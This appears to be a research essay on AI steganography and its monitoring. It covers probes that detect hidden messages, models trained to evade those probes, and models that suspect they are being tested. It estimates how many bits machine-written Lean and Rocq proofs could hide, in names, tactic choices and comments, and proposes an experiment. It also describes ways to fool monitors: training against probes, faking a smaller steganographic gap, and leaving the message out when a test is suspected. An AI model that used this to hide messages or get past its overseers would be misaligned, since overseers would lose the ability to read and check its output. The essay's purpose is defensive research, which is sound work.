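One probe separated six of the eight fine-tuned models from the originals. Another, which relied on knowing the encoding, separated only three. The first probe's two failures were both on fully trained versions of Ministral-8B. In the main experiments, this kind of training also made Ministral's writing noticeably less coherent, so a monitor reading the output might have caught what that probe missed.

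These results are promising, but they apply to small models that the researchers had deliberately trained to leak one type of secret in prose. To train the probe, the researchers had to know what the secret was and put many examples of it in prompts. A monitor trained to detect passwords might miss a model leaking customers' names. The probe also needs access to the model's internal activity, which someone who only buys the model's output doesn't have.

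### When the sender has trained against the probe

In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 8 to 14 billion parameters to hide 32-bit secrets in prose. They tested each model with two probes, one linear and one a small neural network. Each probe caught four of the five models, but they missed different ones, so together they caught all five.

The researchers then trained the models further so that probes would detect less in their internal activity. Neither probe detected any of the new versions, even though the training had used only linear probes. The models still delivered 58% to 79% of the secrets with every bit correct, and their average scores across six general ability tests fell by only 1% to 8%. A probe's failure to detect a hidden message is therefore weak evidence that there is none if the sender may have trained the model to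 evade similar probes.

Switching to test prompts that used a fixed sentence template and changed only the topic restored detection. The template left the models less freedom in wording, and both probes then caught all five models. A sender who expected these prompts might train against them too, so the result is better evidence for varying test prompts than for a permanent solution.

The probes may also raise false alarms. The researchers set the threshold so that each probe would exceed it about 5% of the time by chance, and flagged a model only if the probes exceeded it at every depth examined. But they based the threshold on unmodified models, and fine-tuning for an innocent purpose also changes a model, as Westphal and colleagues argued about output. Anyone using the probes would need to test them on many innocently fine-tuned models before relying on an alarm.

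### Testing for the ability in advance

Before relying on a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, a developer may want to know whether the model could hide that reasoning. *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (Shiromani, December 2026) looks for this ability by examining transfer, which is how training on one task changes a model's performance on another. Transfer can be informative because a model usually builds on a skill it already has faster than it learns a new one.

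The choice of tasks matters in a test like this because the results of Schulz and colleagues suggest that progress at hiding messages, or at reasoning in an undisguised code, would be poor evidence of hidden reasoning. A short test could also miss an ability that would emerge with longer training. Even a clear positive result would show only that a model can hide its reasoning, so a monitor would still have to find out whether it does.

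### Models that suspect a test

All of these methods assume that the sender or receiver behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use, which is becoming less safe to assume. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model didn't necessarily act on that possibility, but 凤凰网 reports that AISI also found that models sometimes perform differently when they are monitored.

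A sender that suspects a test could leave out the message. A reading monitor would then find nothing, and a probe might find nothing either. A receiver could distort the steganographic gap by pretending the text was less useful than it was. In the example with gains of 40 and 10 points, a receiver that pretended to gain only 10 would reduce the gap to zero.

Anwar and colleagues argue that this is hard to do. A receiver that ignored the text completely would look suspicious, so it would have to imitate the comparison model's gain without knowing what that gain was. The monitor can make this harder by keeping the comparison model secret or using several comparison models. The researchers haven't tested the idea on a receiver trying to deceive them.

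The experiments with probes and the steganographic gap mostly used fairly small or older models, which researchers had usually trained to encode information. Those models had no obvious reason to behave differently when someone was checking. A test on a current model would be more convincing if it also included outputs from ordinary work that the model had no reason to think anyone would check for hidden messages.

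## What the results do not yet show about proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program that checks a mathematical proof step by step. It is stricter than any monitor in these experiments, but it checks only whether the proof is valid, and a valid proof could still contain a hidden message. This now matters in practice because language models write proofs that run to millions of lines, and people accept them based on the check, without reading them in full.

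### From a statement to a checked proof

In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the writer first gives a statement, which is the theorem in a formal language, and then a script, usually a series of commands called tactics. Lean runs the tactics to build a proof object (also called a proof term), which spells out every logical step. A small program called the kernel then checks that the object proves the statement.

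According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel only checks proof objects. Tactics can therefore be as complicated as anyone likes. The worst a buggy tactic can do is produce an object that the kernel rejects, which is why *Type Checking in Lean 4* classes tactics as untrusted code. Rocq, another proof assistant, has the same division between tactics and kernel.

Here is a short theorem with a proof, adapted from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

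```lean
theorem swap (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : b = a := by
  exact h.symm
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement: for any natural numbers a and b, if a = b, then b = a. The assumption that a = b has the name `h`. The script applies a library rule that turns an equation around. Lean also accepts this proof:

```lean
theorem swap (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : b = a := by
  rw [h]
```

This script uses `h` to replace a with b in the goal, which becomes b = b, and Lean accepts that without further proof. A sender could transmit one bit by choosing between the two scripts, as with the two versions of `is_adult`.

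A third script, `exact Eq.symm h`, is `exact h.symm` written out in full. Someone who reads the scripts can tell all three apart, so the choice can convey up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. But Lean builds the same proof object from `h.symm` and `Eq.symm h`, so someone who sees only the objects can distinguish two cases and receive at most 1 bit.

### What an accepted proof leaves open

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, however the writer found the proof. This is a much stronger guarantee than passing tests provides for a program.

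People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Once the theorem statement is fixed, the writer can choose almost everything about the proof. Only some of those choices remain in the proof object that Lean builds.

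| The writer's choice | Does it survive into the proof object? |
| --- | --- |
| Comments and layout | No |
| Names of lemmas (intermediate theorems) | Yes |
| Names of variables and assumptions inside a proof | Yes, although the kernel ignores them |
| Order of lemmas that don't depend on each other | Not reliably |
| Choice of tactic | Only if the tactics build different objects |
| A tactic that changes nothing | Usually not |
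| A fact proved along the way but never used | Usually |
| A lemma that the final theorem never uses | Not if the object includes only what the theorem depends on |

Passing on only the proof object would destroy a message hidden in the comments but not one hidden in the names. A tool could replace the names with numbers, much as a normaliser renames variables in code, but the difference between `h.symm` and `rw [h]` would still be visible in the structure of the argument.

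A monitor can rewrite proofs more freely than programs because Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. Nothing that builds on a theorem can depend on how someone proved it, so the monitor can replace a whole proof without breaking later work.

This doesn't apply to definitions, because everything that uses a definition depends on its content. According to Xena, one formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The monitor can rename things in those lines, but deeper edits could change what the theorem means.

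### How much of a proof is dispensable

In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) measured how far they could shorten Lean proofs written by other models. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to propose shorter versions. Lean checked each proposal, and the tool repeated the process from the shortest valid one. The table gives lengths in tokens.

| Proofs | Length before | Length after | Average cut per proof |
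| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| miniF2F, 194 proofs of mostly school-level problems | 334 on average | 75 on average | 87% |
| PutnamBench, 75 proofs from a university competition | 1,468 on average | 811 on average | 57% |
| Four proofs from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8,658 to 36,478 | 4,002 to 20,506 | 44% to 54% |

The averages in the last column give a short proof as much weight as a long one. The tool cut the total length of the miniF2F proofs by about 78% and that of the PutnamBench proofs by about 45%. These figures are lower than the averages because the tool shortened long proofs by a smaller percentage. Long proofs may contain less padding, but the PutnamBench proofs were also about four times as long as those in the model's training data, so the tool may have been less able to shorten them.

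Removing tactics that did nothing accounted for little of the saving, taking the miniF2F average only from 334 tokens to 302. The rest required proving some part of the theorem in a different way. The token count is also unaffected by comments or the length of names, so it leaves out two of the easiest places to put a message.

A proof's capacity to carry a hidden message depends on how many acceptable versions it has, and length is a poor guide to that number. If a proof contains one optional detour of 50 lines, the sender can convey 1 bit by including it or leaving it out. Twenty independent choices like the one between `h.symm` and `rw [h]` can convey 20 bits, even if every line of the proof is needed. Finding a shorter proof shows only that at least two versions exist, not that a message could fill 87% of a typical proof.

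Another of the paper's results is a slightly better guide. In one test, the model made 64 attempts to simplify each proof, and Lean accepted 63% of them on miniF2F and 27% on PutnamBench, or about 40 and 17 valid versions per proof. If these versions were all different, choosing among them would convey about 5.3 bits on miniF2F and 4.1 bits on PutnamBench.

Those figures may be too high, because Gu and colleagues don't report how many of the versions were duplicates, and some would probably look odd beside the sender's usual work. They may also be too low, because a stronger model with more attempts would find more. I wouldn't put much weight on either number, but they are at least counts of alternatives, unlike the percentages for length.

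Training can also reduce the variety of proofs a model writes. When the researchers rewarded the model for short proofs, its single attempts improved, but 32 attempts were hardly better than one because the attempts had become more alike. A developer who rewards short proofs to make them readable might therefore also leave a sender less room to hide information.

### Proofs that nobody has read in full

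On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the proof's Lean code, shows 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Three days after the release, Maier (2026) wrote in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof had around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from end to end.

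The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence in the proof within about a day. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the result. These checks are good reasons to believe the theorem, but they provide no evidence about whether the proof carries a hidden message.

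The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof object, which protected them from any malicious code in the scripts. But a file that doesn't run can still contain hidden information, and this one was far too big to read. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives its unpacked size as 61.6 gigabytes.

Better checkers wouldn't prevent hidden messages, because a sender can hide one in a valid proof. In *Riemann con leche*, for example, Breitner (2026) describes building a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, but it would still accept a valid proof with a message hidden in it. He built it partly because people worried that AI agents might exploit bugs in the kernel, although he had not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

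Nothing suggests that Alpöge's proof contains a hidden message. But even at one bit per 1,000 lines, a proof of that length could hold about 17,000 bits, or roughly 2 kilobytes of text.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it has about 76,000 lines and that six kernels accepted it. The original has about 15 million lines, according to Jay (2026) in the Chinese news report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. The same theorems could therefore be proved with about 99.5% fewer lines.

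Pruning alone achieved far less. Jay reports that deleting unused code would have saved at most about 8%. Dehaye (2026) records in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* that volunteers had cut the original by about a fifth by 26 November. Sernau's version needed entirely new arguments in some places.

The volunteers then turned to a longer, more readable edition that Sernau had released alongside the compact one. Dehaye found that the longer edition still had about 480,000 lines after more than 2,000 further changes, even though the compact edition was less than a quarter as long. Failing to shorten a proof is therefore weak evidence that few alternatives exist.

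A rewrite this deep would probably destroy most messages hidden in the original's wording. But Claude wrote both versions, and a monitor who suspected the sender would not want a model from the same family to do the rewriting.

Verified software raises a different problem, because both the program and its proof could hide information. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, which describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) gives the total length of the proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that the proofs are in Rocq and take about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about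 33 lines per instruction.

The proofs rule out crashes on any input of up to 64 megabytes, but not a hidden message in the program. Both versions of `is_adult` would satisfy the same requirement, and also a stricter one that specified the right answer for every age.

### What might carry over from code, pictures and prose

No published experiment appears to have had one language model hide a payload in a Lean, Rocq or Isabelle proof and another recover it. The closest evidence comes from code watermarks, which encode information in the choice of variable names and the choice between equivalent constructs. Proof scripts offer the same choices, so a program could probably hide a few bits in them in much the same way.

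It is less clear how well a model would do without such a program. Some tactics search for a proof and depend on the exact form of the goal, so a change that looks harmless can make a later step fail. But Lean rejects a broken proof immediately, so the sender can try again until it finds a version that works and carries the payload.

The result of Lean's proof check would also be a convenient reward in training. Gu and colleagues explain that provers trained by reinforcement learning often write bloated proofs because they are rewarded only for correctness. That reward neither encourages nor discourages hidden messages, as long as the proof remains valid.

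Claude Fable 5.1's pictures are weaker evidence about proof assistants, because the writer has much less freedom in placing a proof step than in placing a star. There is also no picture to look at once the kernel has accepted a proof. The model's ability to invent a scheme that another model can work out might still carry over to proofs.

The prose results apply directly to comments. Alpöge's original had almost none, but the readable edition has about 177,000 lines that are comments, documentation or blank. A monitor can delete them all without affecting the proof check. For the proof itself, the prose results on hidden reasoning are probably more relevant than those on first letters. A proof's names are arbitrary, like the choices in the packing task, but its argument is constrained, as in the maths solutions where models struggled to hide their reasoning.

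The biggest uncertainty is how much information a model can hide in proofs as theorems get harder. A model that can barely find one proof has no alternatives to choose from. The drop in accepted simplifications from 63% to 27% between the two collections is consistent with this, although a small model might struggle with longer proofs anyway. But a hard theorem usually breaks into many easy lemmas, and each may leave small choices open, so a proof could still have thousands of free details even if its overall argument is nearly forced.

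The monitor's options also depend on how hard the theorem is. If it is easy, the monitor can give only the statement to another model and use that model's proof, written without seeing the sender's. The kernel guarantees that the new proof establishes the same theorem, whereas tests can't guarantee that a rewritten program is equivalent to the original. For a theorem as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, the other model would probably need to see the sender's proof and could then copy some of the sender's choices.

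### An experiment on proofs

A direct test would need theorems that range from easy to hard for the sender. A simple measure of difficulty is how often the sender proves a theorem when it isn't hiding information, so the experimenter might pick groups of theorems that the sender proves in about 90%, 50% and 10% of such trials. The experimenter should write all the statements and definitions, and check afterwards that the sender hasn't altered them.

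The payloads could be random strings of 1, 4, 8 and 16 bits. As controls, the same model would prove the same theorems with no payload, which would also show how much its proofs normally vary.

With a one-bit payload, it takes about 200 proofs to reliably distinguish a 60% recovery rate from guessing. Testing four payload sizes and a clean condition at each of three difficulty levels would therefore require 3,000 finished proofs. At the hardest level, the sender would need about 2,000 trials to produce 200 clean proofs.

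The experimenter should also record how many trials fail and how many attempts the sender makes in each. Counting only finished proofs could make hiding seem easy even if the payload caused most proofs to fail. Extra attempts might also alert a monitor who can see the sender's logs.

One of two equally able receivers would know the agreed scheme, and the other would not. Anwar and colleagues use this comparison to define the steganographic gap. The receiver without the scheme should also get some proofs that hide a word from a known list, because it can't tell when it has decoded a random string correctly. Both receivers should see some proofs with no hidden message, without being told which proofs those are.

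Each proof would then go through several stages of normalisation, with the receivers reading the result of each.

| What the receiver sees | What could still carry the payload |
| --- | --- |
| The script as written | Everything the sender chose |
| The script in a standard layout, without comments | Names, order, tactics and extra steps |
| The same script with standard names | Order, tactics and extra steps |
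| The proof object, with numbers in place of names | The structure of the argument |
| A version shortened by another model | Whatever that model left in place |
| A new proof by a model that saw only the statement | Nothing |

The last row is a check on the experiment. If a receiver still does better than chance there, information is leaking some other way, perhaps through the choice of theorems.

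If recovery fell to chance once the names were standard, a monitor could rely on a rule-based tool that needs little compute. If a receiver could still read the payload from the numbered proof object, the monitor would need a trusted model to rework the argument. If recovery fell as the theorems got harder and the clean proofs also became more alike, that would suggest that hard theorems leave few alternatives. If the clean proofs stayed varied, the drop would suggest that the sender couldn't prove the theorem and hide the payload at the same time.
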